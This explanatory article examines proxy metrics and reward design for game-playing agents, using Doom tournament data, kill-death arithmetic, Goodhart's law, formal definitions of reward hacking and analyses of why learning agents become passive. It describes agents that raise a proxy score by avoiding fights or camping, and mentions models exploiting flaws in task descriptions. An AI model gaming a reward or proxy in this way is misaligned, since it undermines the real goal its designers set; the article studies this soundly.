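# Proxy metrics and reward design for competitive game-playing agents

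## Scores, rewards and proxies in competitive games

A proxy is a measurable number that people use in place of something they cannot easily measure. People judge programs that play competitive games, called agents or bots, by proxies such as kills divided by deaths. Many bots also learn to play by trying to increase another proxy, the reward. Both numbers usually go up when a bot plays better, but they can also go up when it hides in a corner, avoids every even fight or gathers bonus points while losing the match. Reward design means choosing what to reward a bot for, so that the rewarded behaviour is what its designers intended.

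Much of the early evidence comes from Doom, a 1993 first-person shooter. *ViZDoom Competitions* (Wydmuch, Kempka and Jaśkowski, 2018) describes two tournaments, held in 2016 and 2017, for bots that had to play Doom using only the screen image.

### The deathmatch and its scoreboard

The bots competed in deathmatches, free-for-all games in which dead players return to the map, or respawn, and play continues until time runs out. In 2016 a match lasted 10 minutes. Bots respawned immediately, as far as possible from the other players, and could not be hurt for the first two seconds. They could pick up ammunition, medical kits and armour around the maps. In one of the two tracks, every bot had a rocket launcher on a map of cramped spaces, where a rocket that hit a wall could kill a nearby opponent as easily as the bot that fired it.

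A player scores a kill by causing an opponent's death. A suicide is a death that a player causes by its own action, such as firing a rocket at a nearby wall. The tournament ranked bots by frags, which in Doom means kills minus suicides. The kill-death ratio, or K/D, is kills divided by all deaths, including suicides. The two measures can rank the same players differently because deaths caused by opponents count in K/D but not in frags.

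| Player | Kills | Suicides | Deaths | Frags | K/D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 18 | 2 | 24 | 16 | 0.75 |
| Ben | 15 | 0 | 15 | 15 | 1.00 |
| Cleo | 12 | 0 | 8 | 12 | 1.50 |

Ada has the most frags but the lowest K/D. Her 22 deaths to opponents don't reduce her frags, but K/D includes them along with her two suicides. K/D also doesn't reflect how much a player did, so Cleo would have the same 1.50 with three kills and two deaths. The tournament tables also give frags divided by deaths, which is close to K/D but penalizes suicides more, since each one lowers the numerator and raises the denominator.

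Every kill is also a death for another player, so the 47 deaths in the match equal the 45 kills plus the two suicides. If one player finishes with a K/D above 1, at least one other player must finish below 1.

Researchers still use K/D. *Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games* (2026) reports it for each type of agent over 4,000 episodes, along with health pickups, shooting accuracy and damage.

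### How an agent learns from reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to earn a higher numerical reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that earns reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and loses some for breaking it. At each step the agent observes its situation and chooses an action, and the environment returns a reward, which is often zero. Training changes the agent's policy, which is the rule it uses to choose actions.

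What the agent tries to increase is the return, a sum of all the rewards still to come in which later ones count for less:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the current step, r₁ the reward at the next, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. Lample and Chaplot (2016, *Playing FPS Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*) used a discount factor of 0.99 for Arnold, the bot they built for the Doom tournaments. Doom runs at 35 frames a second and Arnold chose an action every fifth frame, so it made seven decisions a second. At that rate, a reward ten seconds away counted for about half its value, and a reward a minute away for less than two per cent.

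Arnold's learning algorithm estimated the return from each possible action, and the policy took the action with the highest estimate. These estimates were worthless early in training, so the agent began by acting entirely at random, and the share of random actions fell to a tenth over the first million steps. The agent kept the million most recent frames in memory and repeatedly drew small samples from them to correct its estimates.

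Suppose the only reward is one point per kill. An untrained agent acting at random scores only if it happens to meet an enemy, face the right way and fire a slow rocket that arrives before the enemy has moved. Nearly every entry in the memory will therefore have a reward of zero, which gives the algorithm no reason to prefer one action to another. When a kill does come, it comes some time after the decisions that led to it, and those decisions are mixed with dozens of irrelevant ones. Rewarding only wins would be worse, because the agent would get a single number for a whole match, and a ten-minute match at Arnold's pace contains about 4,200 decisions.

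Lample and Chaplot addressed this with reward shaping, adding small rewards and penalties for intermediate events. This is common practice. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) describes frequent, informative rewards as often necessary for an agent to discover a rare or delayed objective within a practical amount of training. Designers therefore often knowingly adopt a proxy, because the reward closest to what they want is too hard for the agent to learn from.

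### Four things that "score" can mean

Arguments about game-playing agents easily go wrong because "score" can mean what the designers want, the official score under the rules, the evaluation metric that researchers report, or the training reward, and these four were all different for Arnold.

The tournament's organisers wanted bots that could understand their surroundings from the image, find their way, explore, and handle opponents, all at the same time. The official score was frags, although no single number measures all of these abilities.

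In their own tests against Doom's built-in bots, Lample and Chaplot evaluated their agent by its kill-to-death ratio (K/D). An agent can improve its K/D by camping (staying in one area and waiting for enemies), so they also reported kills, deaths, suicides and the number of objects the agent picked up.

The training reward was also different, and each of Arnold's two neural networks, one for fighting and one for navigation, had its own. The fighting network earned reward for kills and for picking up items, and lost it for suicides, losing health and using ammunition. The navigation network trained on a map without enemies. It earned reward for picking up items and a little for distance covered, and lost some for walking on lava. The navigation reward was meant to help Arnold beat opponents, but no part of it depended on them.

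These differences can change which design looks better. Lample and Chaplot ran Arnold for 15 minutes on the rocket-launcher map with and without its navigation network. Without it, Arnold made 167 kills and died 36 times, including 15 suicides, for 152 frags (kills minus suicides) and a K/D of 4.64. With it, Arnold made 138 kills and died 25 times, including 10 suicides, for 128 frags and a K/D of 5.52. The navigation network therefore raised K/D, the evaluation metric, but lowered frags, the official score. Fifteen minutes of play is weak evidence for which version was better, and on the larger sets of maps both measures were higher with navigation.

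### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes a version in which a pattern seen in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by people trying to use it for control. The better-known version, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", goes back to *'Improving ratings'* (Strathern, 1997), an article on the auditing of British universities. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the law with exams. Marks normally go with knowledge, but a student under enough pressure may cheat, which raises the mark without adding knowledge. Under the law, training an agent on a proxy should improve performance on the real goal at first,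 then damage it past some point. Karwowski and colleagues looked for this rise and fall in thousands of small artificial worlds, such as grids and branching trees, each with a true reward and a set of imperfect substitutes. They found it in 19.3% of their experiments, so it is common but far from inevitable, at least in worlds with a single agent and no opponents.

Reward hacking occurs when an agent does well by the proxy reward and badly by the true one. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) while J_true(π) > J_true(π′), where J(π) is the expected return of policy π. That is, the proxy ranks the worse policy higher. The paper's example is a robot that should clean three rooms of equal value but earns reward only for the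 attic. Cleaning the attic alone earns one point and cleaning the other two rooms earns none, though cleaning the attic does half as much useful work. On the invented scoreboard, Ada and Cleo would show the same reversal if frags were the true goal and K/D the proxy.

By this standard almost every proxy is hackable. Skalse and colleagues proved that if an agent may use any policy, including randomised ones, a proxy that distinguishes between policies at all is unhackable only when it ranks them exactly as the true reward does. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that knowing a proxy is hackable does not show whether the trained policy is good or bad. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) proposed a test based on the outcome. The proxy and the true reward must first be correlated under a base policy, which is some ordinary way of behaving. Reward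 hacking has occurred if optimising the proxy then leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. This test fits game metrics well. K/D may be a fair guide to skill among players who all look for fights, but a bot trained to raise it has hacked the reward if it ends up playing deathmatch worse than an ordinary player would.

Strictly, the term "reward hacking" applies to training. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models (2026)* separates it from "deployment-time specification gaming", in which a finished model exploits flaws in the task description it receives. A language model that plays a shooter from written instructions may never have received a reward in that game, so a poor style of play doesn't necessarily come from a badly designed game reward. The underlying problem persists in newer systems. Dharna and colleagues collected cases from several branches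 of machine learning and concluded that modern models' abilities can make such failures worse.

### Scores depend on the opponents

The result of a match, unlike a cleaning robot's score, depends on who else is playing, so the same policy can earn very different scores against different opponents.

In three-minute games against ten of Doom's built-in bots, Arnold averaged 27.6 kills and 5.0 deaths. Lample and Chaplot give its kill-to-death ratio (K/D) as 5.12, though dividing the two averages gives 5.52. In five-minute games against human players on the same map, it averaged 8.0 kills and 6.0 deaths, a K/D of 1.33. The humans averaged 11.2 deaths, of which 3.2 were suicides, and the remaining 8.0 match Arnold's kills. Both K/Ds are valid, but each depends on Arnold's opponents as well as on Arnold.

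Opponents may not rank consistently from weak to strong, so an agent's score against one may not predict its score against another. In *Reinforcement Learning Agent for a 2D Shooter Game (2025)*, one trained agent won 94% of its games against the rule-based program whose play it had first learned from, 76% against a second rule-based program and only 66% against an opponent labelled "random". The paper suggests that the training data were probably too few or too similar, because the agent had trained against the same opponent throughout.

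Scores are also hard to compare across years. The bot F1 won the rocket-launcher track of the 2016 Doom tournament with 559 frags. When the organisers entered it again in 2017, it came fifth with 164, though that year also had fewer matches and a new ten-second wait before respawning.

What an agent learns in training also depends on its opponents. Whether it gains reward by waiting in a corner depends on whether opponents come looking for it, so a designer who replaces timid opponents with aggressive ones changes what the agent will learn, even if the reward function stays the same. Under self-play, where an agent trains against copies or earlier versions of itself, the opponents change as the agent does. A rising K/D may then mean that the agent has improved, or only that its latest opponents have developed a habit it can exploit.

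## What the kill-death ratio rewards

An agent can raise its kill-death ratio (K/D) by becoming more skilled or by taking only the fights it is likely to win. A simple model shows how much the choice of fights alone can raise K/D.

### Choosing which fights to accept

Suppose an agent meets opponents at a steady rate of L a minute and can accept or decline each fight. Before choosing, it is given p, its chance of winning, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. An accepted fight ends when the agent either kills the opponent or dies, and a declined fight has no effect. The agent accepts a fight only if p is above t, its engagement threshold.

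It then accepts a share 1 − t of the fights. Its chances in those fights are spread evenly between t and 1, so on average it wins (1 + t)/2 of them and loses (1 − t)/2. Multiplying gives its kills and deaths per minute:

kills = L(1 − t²)/2

deaths = L(1 − t)²/2

Dividing kills by deaths gives K/D = (1 + t)/(1 − t). Subtracting deaths from kills gives L·t(1 − t). For every 100 fights on offer, three thresholds produce these results:

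| Threshold t | Fights accepted | Kills | Deaths | Kills minus deaths | K/D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 37.5 | 12.5 | 25 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 9 | 19 |

The agent is equally skilled in all three rows. If only kills count, it should accept every fight, because even an unfavorable one might produce a kill. Kills minus deaths is highest at t = 0.5, where the agent accepts every fight it is more likely to win than lose. K/D has no best threshold, since it keeps rising as t approaches 1. At t = 0.99, the agent accepts one fight in a hundred and has a K/D of 199.

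A different spread of win chances would change these numbers, but K/D would still rise with the threshold. Raising the threshold always removes the agent's remaining fights that it is least likely to win, which raises its average chance of winning the others.

Human players seem to have found the same strategy. PlayStation's *Seven Tips to Improve Score Per Minute (SPM) in Call of Duty* notes that a player can have the best K/D and a low score per minute after spending most matches "playing it safe". The article gives advice to players without data, but its description fits the bottom row of the table well.

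The model leaves out the opponent's choice of whether to fight. If one side has a 70% chance of winning a fight, the other has 30%. When both can walk away and both insist on better than even odds, they never fight. An agent can therefore get a high K/D by being selective about fights only if its opponents accept worse odds or can't escape.

### The price of a death

Suppose a score gives one point for a kill and takes off w points for a death. A fight is then worth p − w(1 − p) points on average, which is above zero only when

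p > w/(1 + w)

With a penalty of w kills per death, the agent should fight only when its probability of winning is above w/(1 + w). With no penalty, it should accept every fight. A penalty of one kill per death puts the threshold at 0.5, three kills at 0.75, and nine kills at 0.9.

Some scores that players use have a fixed penalty of this kind. *Kill-to-death ratio*, an article in Halopedia, a fan encyclopedia of the Halo shooters, gives the formula for Halo 5's KDA ratio. Despite its name, this statistic is a difference, equal to kills plus a third of a point for each assist, minus deaths. Ignoring assists, its threshold is 0.5. The League of Legends Wiki, which covers a team battle game, describes a "dominance factor" that adds two points for a kill and subtracts three for a death. This penalty of 1.5 kills per death puts the threshold at 0.6.

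Frag scores deduct nothing when an opponent kills the bot, so under that score the minimum chance of winning that justifies an ordinary fight is zero. Each such death still set the bot back slightly relative to its rivals, because it gave one of them a point. In an eight-player match, that point raised the average score of the other seven by 1/7, so a bot trying to maximise its lead over that average should have declined fights it had less than a one-in-eight chance of winning.

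### The penalty inside a ratio

How much a kill adds to K/D depends on how many times the player has died. A kill adds 0.5 to the ratio of a player with two deaths, but only 0.1 to that of a player with ten. No fixed number of points per kill and per death will therefore add up to K/D, which makes it awkward to use in reinforcement learning, where rewards are summed.

Ma, Liu and Xia (2025), in *Sharpe Ratio Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, had the same difficulty with a financial ratio of return to risk. They avoided it with a method named after Dinkelbach, whose *On Nonlinear Fractional Programming* appeared in 1967. Dinkelbach credited the underlying theorem to a 1966 article by Jagannathan and related the method to one in Isbell and Marlow's "Attrition games" (1956).

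Applied to K/D, the result is short. Let r be the highest K/D that any available policy can reach, and assume that every policy leads to at least some deaths. A policy then reaches r if and only if it maximises

kills − r × deaths

The proof is that no policy has a K/D above r, so kills − r × deaths is never above zero and equals zero only for a policy whose K/D is exactly r. *Optimal Nudging* (2015) states the same result for learning agents in general, with total reward in place of kills and total cost in place of deaths.

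An agent that maximises K/D therefore behaves as if each death cost it r kills, and its engagement threshold is r/(1 + r).

The assumption about deaths matters. Ibaraki, Ishii and colleagues (1976), in *Algorithms for Quadratic Fractional Programming Problems*, likewise require the bottom of the fraction to be above zero. In the basic model an agent can bring its deaths as close to zero as it likes, so there is no highest K/D. Real players also die in ways they didn't choose, for example when someone shoots them from behind. Suppose such ambushes kill the agent at a rate of 0.05L, or five times for every 100 fights on offer. Then

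K/D = (1 − t²) / ((1 − t)² + 0.1)

K/D is highest, at about 2.70, when the threshold t is about 0.73. The penalty formula gives the same threshold, since 2.70/3.70 ≈ 0.73. An agent with this threshold declines 73 of the 100 fights it is offered, including some it would win 70% of the time. It makes about 23 kills and dies between eight and nine times, including five deaths from ambushes. With a threshold of 0.5, it would make 37.5 kills, but its K/D would be only 2.14.

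If the agent gets better at avoiding ambushes, so that they kill it only once per 100 fights on offer, its best K/D rises to 6.59 and its best threshold to 0.87, but its kills fall from about 23 to about 12. The higher the K/D an agent can reach, the more kills it needs to offset each death, so a more capable agent should turn down more fights. Even if a mediocre agent plays boldly under K/D, a designer can't assume that a better one will.

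Dinkelbach's method finds r, which isn't known in advance, by repeatedly improving a guess. It starts with any policy, uses that policy's K/D as the penalty for a death, finds the best policy under that penalty, and repeats with the new K/D. If the first policy accepts every fight and ambushes are at 0.05L, K/D goes from 0.91 to 2.07, 2.65 and then 2.70. *Accelerated Dinkelbach Method* (Chen, Zheng and Xia, 2025) reports that the original method converges quadratically when the problem is smooth enough, meaning that each error is roughly proportional to the square of the previous one.

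Tian and Yang (2026) used this idea in *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* to train a small language model to write machine-learning programs that earn as much reward as possible per unit of running time. Their method estimates the achievable reward rate from past attempts, multiplies it by each new attempt's running time, and subtracts the result from that attempt's reward. Within the same time budget, it beat ordinary reinforcement learning by an average of 19.2% on one set of tasks and by 85.7% on another. A designer could similarly train a shooter agent for K/D by subtracting the current estimate of r for each death. This penalty would grow as the agent improved.

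### Zero deaths, small numbers and averages

A very selective agent often finishes a match without dying, which leaves its K/D undefined. Suppose it gets two chances to fight per minute in a ten-minute match, uses a threshold of 0.9 and is never ambushed. It can expect 1.9 kills and 0.1 deaths per match, and if fights arrive at random, it will finish about nine matches in ten with no deaths.

The kill-death ratio is undefined for a player with no deaths, and the League of Legends Wiki gives two common ways of handling this. One is to count zero deaths as one. A player with ten kills then has a ratio of 10 with either no deaths or one, so the first death doesn't change the score and the second halves it. The other is to call any deathless match "perfect", which ranks a player with one kill and no deaths above a player with 30 kills and one death. A player who has not yet died therefore has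 more reason to avoid dying under the second convention than under the first.

The ratio also swings sharply when a player has few deaths. A player with 20 kills and four deaths has a K/D of 5. One more kill raises it to 5.25, and one more death lowers it to 4, so a player trying to maximize expected K/D should take one last fight only with at least an 80% chance of winning. At four kills and one death, the threshold is 67%. A player who follows K/D closely will therefore tend to become more careful as a good match goes on.

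A player's kill-death ratio over several matches also depends on how the matches are combined. One can pool them, dividing total kills by total deaths, or average the ratios from each match. Suppose a player makes ten kills in each of two matches. With five deaths in each match, both methods give 2. With one death in the first match and nine in the second, the pooled ratio is still 2, but the average of 10 and 1.11 is 5.56. Averaging therefore rewards a player for concentrating deaths in a few bad matches, because each additional death in a match lowers that match's ratio by less than the one before.

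Statisticians generally warn against averaging ratios. *Ratios* (2007), a guide for researchers, says that the average of several ratios can be biased and much more variable than the ratio of the averages. *Ratio Estimation in SIMS Analysis* (2011), which deals with counts in chemical measurement, finds that taking more measurements shrinks the bias of the pooled ratio (one total divided by the other) but doesn't change the bias of averaged ratios. Some game statistics are already pooled. OP.GG's *How is KDA calculated?* says that the site divides a player's total kills and assists by total deaths, so a "perfect" match, one without deaths, adds to the first total but not the second.

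IntelAct, which won one track of the 2016 Doom tournament, had 2.00, 1.33 and 10.83 frags per death on the three maps. The average of these ratios is 4.72, but dividing its total frags by its total deaths gives 3.08. The average is higher because it gives each map equal weight, even though IntelAct died only 12 times on the third map and 47 times on the first.

### The 2016 tournament results

The organisers ran 12 matches in each track, for two hours of play. Track 1 used a single map that entrants knew in advance. Nine bots entered this track, but a match had room for only eight, so one bot sat out each of the first nine matches and the two weakest sat out the last three. Track 2 had seven bots, which started with pistols and played four matches on each of three larger maps they had never seen.

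The table shows the top two bots in each track, with K/D worked out from the totals that Wydmuch and colleagues report.

| Track | Bot | Kills | Suicides | All deaths | Frags | Frags per death | K/D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | F1 | 597 | 38 | 413 | 559 | 1.35 | 1.45 |
| 1 | Arnold | 532 | 119 | 217 | 413 | 1.90 | 2.45 |
| 2 | IntelAct | 297 | 41 | 83 | 256 | 3.08 | 3.58 |
| 2 | Arnold | 167 | 3 | 5 | 164 | 32.8 | 33.4 |

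Arnold came second in both tracks when ranked by frags, but would have come first in both if ranked by either ratio. In Track 2, its ratio was about ten times the winner's.

Which bot did better depends on how heavily deaths should count against kills. If the score is kills minus w times deaths, Arnold beats F1 in Track 1 when w is above 0.33, but beats IntelAct in Track 2 only when w is above 1.67. With w = 1, Arnold would have won Track 1 by 315 to 184 and lost Track 2 by 162 to 214.

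Selectivity alone probably doesn't explain Arnold's high K/D. In the fight-acceptance model, if Arnold and IntelAct were equally skilled and differed only in their thresholds, K/Ds of 33.4 and 3.58 would mean that Arnold made about a sixth as many kills as IntelAct, or roughly 49. Arnold made 167. The model is too crude for the exact figure to mean much, but a gap that large suggests that Arnold won fights that a bot only as skilled as IntelAct would have lost or avoided.

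Wydmuch and colleagues attribute Arnold's few deaths to its crouching. Its developers had hard-coded it to crouch all the time, and no bot in the tournament could aim up or down, so many shots missed it. The other bots had probably never met a crouching player in training and had not learned to respond to one. In two hours of Track 2, opponents killed Arnold twice, and its other three deaths were suicides. Crouching can explain this result without camping, which Lample and Chaplot had seen in earlier versions of their agent.

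Crouching protected Arnold much less in Track 1, where opponents killed it 98 times. A likely reason is that the rockets used there could kill without a direct hit. The organisers disabled crouching in 2017, and Arnold's successor in Track 2 scored only 1.25 frags per death. The maps, the opponents and the bot itself had also changed, so the drop can't be attributed to the crouching ban alone.

Arnold's Track 2 ratio would also be very sensitive to a few deaths even if crouching had been a real skill. Five more deaths in two hours would have halved it from 32.8 to 16.4, but would have lowered IntelAct's only from 3.08 to 2.91. If deaths come at random, a bot that averages five will quite often have three or seven, which with 164 frags would put its ratio anywhere from 23 to 55. Arnold rarely died in the tournament, but five deaths are too few to tell whether it was ten times or five times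 as good as IntelAct at staying alive.

### How suicides enter the scores

More than half of Arnold's deaths in Track 1, 119 out of 217, were suicides, which lower both frags and K/D. Without them, Arnold's K/D would rise from 2.45 to 5.43 and its frags from 413 to 532. F1 would still have more frags, even with its own suicides counted.

The two scores also reward different decisions about when to risk a suicide. Suppose a bot can fire a rocket at close range with a 60% chance of killing its opponent and a 50% chance of killing itself. Under frags, the shot's expected value is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, a small gain. Under K/D, if the bot's best ratio is 2.45, a death cancels out 2.45 kills, so the expected value is 0.6 − 1.23 = −0.63, a clear loss.

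Frags per death also improves with each extra death at an opponent's hands when a bot's frag count is negative. Frag counts can fall well below zero. In Track 1, the bot Ivomi killed itself 727 times and finished with −578 frags. WallDestroyerXxx finished with −130 frags and 315 deaths, or −0.41 frags per death. If opponents had killed it another 100 times, its ratio would have risen to −0.31. K/D doesn't have this fault because kills can't be negative.

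Lample and Chaplot give Arnold's K/D against the built-in bots as 5.12 rather than 5.52, possibly because the two ratios are easy to mix up. Subtracting Arnold's 2.0 suicides from its kills before dividing by deaths gives exactly 5.12. Their figure for human players, 1.52, is kills divided by deaths without subtracting suicides. If they did mix up the ratios, the comparison understates Arnold's lead.

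### Hackable scores

IntelAct beat Arnold on frags, 256 to 164, but Arnold had the higher K/D. Skalse and colleagues call a pair of scores hackable if they can rank two agents in opposite orders, as happened here. Their definition covers only scores that are sums of rewards, which K/D isn't, but Dinkelbach's result allows K/D to be replaced with kills minus w times deaths, where w is a fixed weight. That score is a sum, and it puts Arnold ahead for every w above 1.67.

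The definition concerns expected scores, but the tournament gives only one set of 12 matches. IntelAct and Arnold also faced slightly different opponents, because each played against the other. The gaps are wide enough that neither problem is likely to reverse the ranking.

The definition is symmetric, so it doesn't identify which score is the proxy. Someone who cares most about survival could call K/D the true goal and say the organisers wrongly ranked IntelAct first because they counted frags. Skalse and colleagues admit this symmetry is awkward. A policy that scores well on the true goal and badly on the proxy is much less worrying than the reverse, because training on the proxy is unlikely to produce it.

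Whether two scores are hackable also depends on which policies are in the set. Without Arnold, K/D ranks the other six Track 2 bots in the same order as frags, the official score. Someone who compared the two scores on only those six would have had no sign that a bot with one hard-coded key press could make the rankings differ.

Two scores that rank every bot on a list the same way can still disagree about a bot that mixes strategies. In Track 2, IntelAct, third-placed TUHO and last-placed WallDestroyerXxx rank in that order both on frags (256, 51 and −9) and on kills minus deaths (214, −4 and −154). Suppose another bot chooses at random before each match, playing like IntelAct 30% of the time and like WallDestroyerXxx otherwise. If the tournament totals are treated as expected scores, it would average about 71 frags, more than TUHO, but about −44 on kills minus deaths, less than TUHO. Skalse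 and colleagues use mixtures like this to show why almost every proxy is hackable when an agent may use any policy.

They also considered keeping only policies that come close to the best possible proxy score, or only policies that are nearly free of randomness. Neither restriction helps, because both sets still contain a continuous range of policies. With a finite list of policies, there is always a second score that differs from the first without reversing the order of any pair, although it may have to treat some policies as equal.

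Skalse and colleagues say their definition may be too strict. They suggest counting a reversal only when the loss on the true goal exceeds some minimum, or weighting each reversal by how likely training is to come across it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the test by Laidlaw and colleagues, which uses an ordinary base policy for comparison, as less strict.

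By that test, Arnold is not a case of reward hacking. It scored 164 frags in Track 2, where the middle bot scored 18, so it was far better than an ordinary entrant at the official task. It also wasn't trained on K/D and didn't learn to crouch.

In the fight-acceptance model with ambushes at 0.05L, an agent that maximises K/D makes about 23 kills per 100 fights on offer, while an agent that accepts every fight makes 50. This is reward hacking if the true goal is kills, and kills correlate with K/D in ordinary play. But if the true goal is kills minus deaths, the agent that maximises K/D does better, scoring about 15 compared with −5 for the agent that accepts every fight.

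## How learning agents become passive

An agent can become passive even if its designer never rewards passivity. The fight-acceptance model assumes that the agent already knows its chance of winning each fight, but a learning agent starts with no skill. It has to learn from its own results whether fighting is worthwhile, and early in training it usually isn't.

### Learning to avoid before learning to fight

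Suppose an agent gains one point for a kill, loses one for a death and gets nothing for walking away. At the start of training it wins 10% of its fights, so a fight is worth 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 points on average, and walking away is the better choice. Walking away is also easier to learn, because the agent only has to turn and move, whereas to win it must find the opponent, aim and fire at the right moment. The agent therefore first learns to avoid fights.

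Suppose each fight raises the agent's chance of winning by a tenth of a percentage point. After 400 fights, its chance reaches 50% and it stops losing points on average, but by then it has lost about 160 points. Every later fight would gain points on average, but an algorithm that compares only the current values of fighting and leaving gives the agent no reason to accept the early losses.

Once the agent prefers to leave, it fights only because training mixes in some random actions. If one meeting in ten still led to a fight, 400 fights would take 4,000 meetings. But most fights need several suitable actions in a row, so they are much rarer than that. When a tenth of actions are random, as in the later part of Arnold's training, five random actions in a row come up once in 100,000 tries, and few of those sequences would be an attack. Stored experience helps only for a while, because Arnold's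 memory kept only recent frames, and an agent that stopped fighting would eventually have no fights left to learn from.

Bad luck can also make an agent avoid an option that is no worse than the alternative. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) analyses this as the "hot stove effect". Learners return to options that began well, which corrects any overestimate, but avoid options that began badly, so underestimates persist.

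In Denrell's example, an option's payoffs have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A learner tries the option twice, then ten more times if the average of those two payoffs is positive, but only once more if it is negative. Its final estimate is the average of all the payoffs it has seen. A first average of +1 leads to an expected final estimate of about 0.17, while a first average of −1 leads to about −0.67, because ten new payoffs dilute the first two more than one does. Across all learners, the estimate averages −0.141, and 58.7% of them finish with an estimate below zero.

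The average error in this set-up is

−σ√k(h − l) / (√(2π)(k + l)(k + h))

where σ is the standard deviation of the payoffs, k is the number of first tries, and h and l are the numbers of further tries after a good and a bad start. The error grows with σ, so options with erratic results suffer most. If the learner gives up completely after a bad start (l = 0), the error in the example grows to −0.235. If it makes the same number of further tries either way, the error disappears.

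Denrell proves that the estimate is too low on average for any distribution of payoffs, as long as better early results always lead to more tries. If learners apply probability theory perfectly, their estimates are right on average, but most are still too low when payoffs follow a bell curve. In Denrell's model, enough further tries will correct the estimate. A game-playing agent has more to lose by avoiding fights, because fighting also builds the skill that would make it worthwhile.

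### Rare rewards, discounting and memory

Rare rewards skew the early estimates. An untrained agent dies often and almost never makes a kill, so it quickly gathers evidence about the harm of contact but very little about the benefit.

Discounting also gives an agent a reason to stall when it is likely to lose, as nearly every agent is early in training. Future penalties shrink along with future rewards, so the agent does better by losing later. At Arnold's discount rate, running away for ten seconds halves the present value of the penalty for dying. An agent that is likely to win has the opposite incentive, since delay shrinks its reward.

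An agent without memory can overestimate the value of avoiding enemies. Doom's standard view covers 90 degrees, so an enemy disappears from the screen when the agent turns away. If the agent chooses actions from the current image alone, it then values its position as if turning away had removed the danger. It also can't tell which rooms it has just searched, which makes looking for opponents less productive.

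Memory alone did not solve the problem of passivity for Arnold. Lample and Chaplot trained single networks for the whole deathmatch with and without a recurrent layer, which carries information from one frame to the next, and both kinds of agent tended to camp.

### Arnold's two networks

The single recurrent network played well in simple scenarios where it could only turn or attack. In deathmatch it fired constantly, apparently on the chance that an enemy would cross its line of fire. Lample and Chaplot concluded that it couldn't reliably detect enemies. They also reported the camping but gave no figure for how often it happened.

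The revised agent used separate networks for fighting and navigation instead of a single network. The fighting network was recurrent and was also trained to predict whether an enemy was visible in the current frame. The game engine supplied the correct answer in training but not in matches. Both tasks used the same image-processing layers, so learning to spot enemies also improved the information used to choose actions. Within a few hours, the network detected enemies with 90% accuracy. After 65 hours of training, its best K/D was above 4.0, while a version without the extra task was still below 2.0. Better detection matters for passivity because an agent that wins more of its fights has less to gain by avoiding them.

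The navigation network was simpler and had no recurrence. Its only actions were moving forward, turning left and turning right. In a match, the fighting network ran at every step. If it detected no enemy, or if Arnold was out of ammunition, the navigation network chose the action.

This arrangement removes most opportunities to camp, without the agent having to learn that camping is a bad idea. The navigation network never met an enemy in training, so it couldn't learn that moving around gets an agent shot. It also took control whenever no enemy was in view, so the fighting network couldn't decide to wait in an empty corridor. Arnold could still turn its back on an enemy, but the navigation network would then move it on. Some tendency to stand still may have survived, since the 2017 version of Arnold had a rule that made it run when stationary.

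Lample and Chaplot ran 15-minute tests of Arnold with and without the navigation network, both on the rocket-launcher map it knew from training and on other maps. On the other maps, Arnold started with a pistol and had to find better weapons. The figures for those maps are averages per map.

| Maps | Navigation | Objects collected | Kills | Deaths | Frags | K/D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known map | Off | 14 | 167 | 36 | 152 | 4.64 |
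| Known map | On | 46 | 138 | 25 | 128 | 5.52 |
| 10 training maps | Off | 52.9 | 43.0 | 15.2 | 41.3 | 2.83 |
| 10 training maps | On | 92.2 | 66.8 | 14.6 | 63.7 | 4.58 |
| 3 unknown test maps | Off | 62.3 | 32.0 | 10.0 | 31.7 | 3.12 |
| 3 unknown test maps | On | 94.7 | 43.0 | 6.0 | 41.7 | 6.94 |

On the unknown maps, navigation raised kills by about a third and more than doubled K/D. Lample and Chaplot attribute the weaker result on the known map to its small size and many bots, which let Arnold find opponents without exploring. On that map, navigation still helped Arnold collect more than three times as many objects, including health packs, and it died less often. They don't explain why it also made fewer kills, but collecting objects may have left it less time for shooting.

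The version without navigation had the lower K/D on every set of maps, even though camping is supposed to raise K/D by avoiding deaths. This version also collected fewer objects and died more often, probably because an agent that stays put on a crowded map still gets into plenty of fights, with less health and ammunition. Staying in one place is therefore different from avoiding fights, and only avoiding fights reliably protects K/D.

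The comparison also doesn't measure how much the split reduced camping. The version without navigation appears to have been the fighting network playing alone, rather than one of the earlier single networks that camped. The evidence that the split reduced camping is what Lample and Chaplot saw while developing the agent.

### Pommerman: agents that stop placing bombs

The problem is clearer in Pommerman, a research game modelled on the console game Bomberman. *Pommerman* (Resnick, Eldridge and colleagues, 2018) describes an 11 × 11 board with an agent in each corner and wooden walls between them. At each step an agent can move, stay still or place a bomb, which explodes ten steps later and kills anyone within reach, including its owner. Agents also need bombs to break through the wood, so an agent that never places one can't reach its opponents. The basic game gives no reward until it ends.

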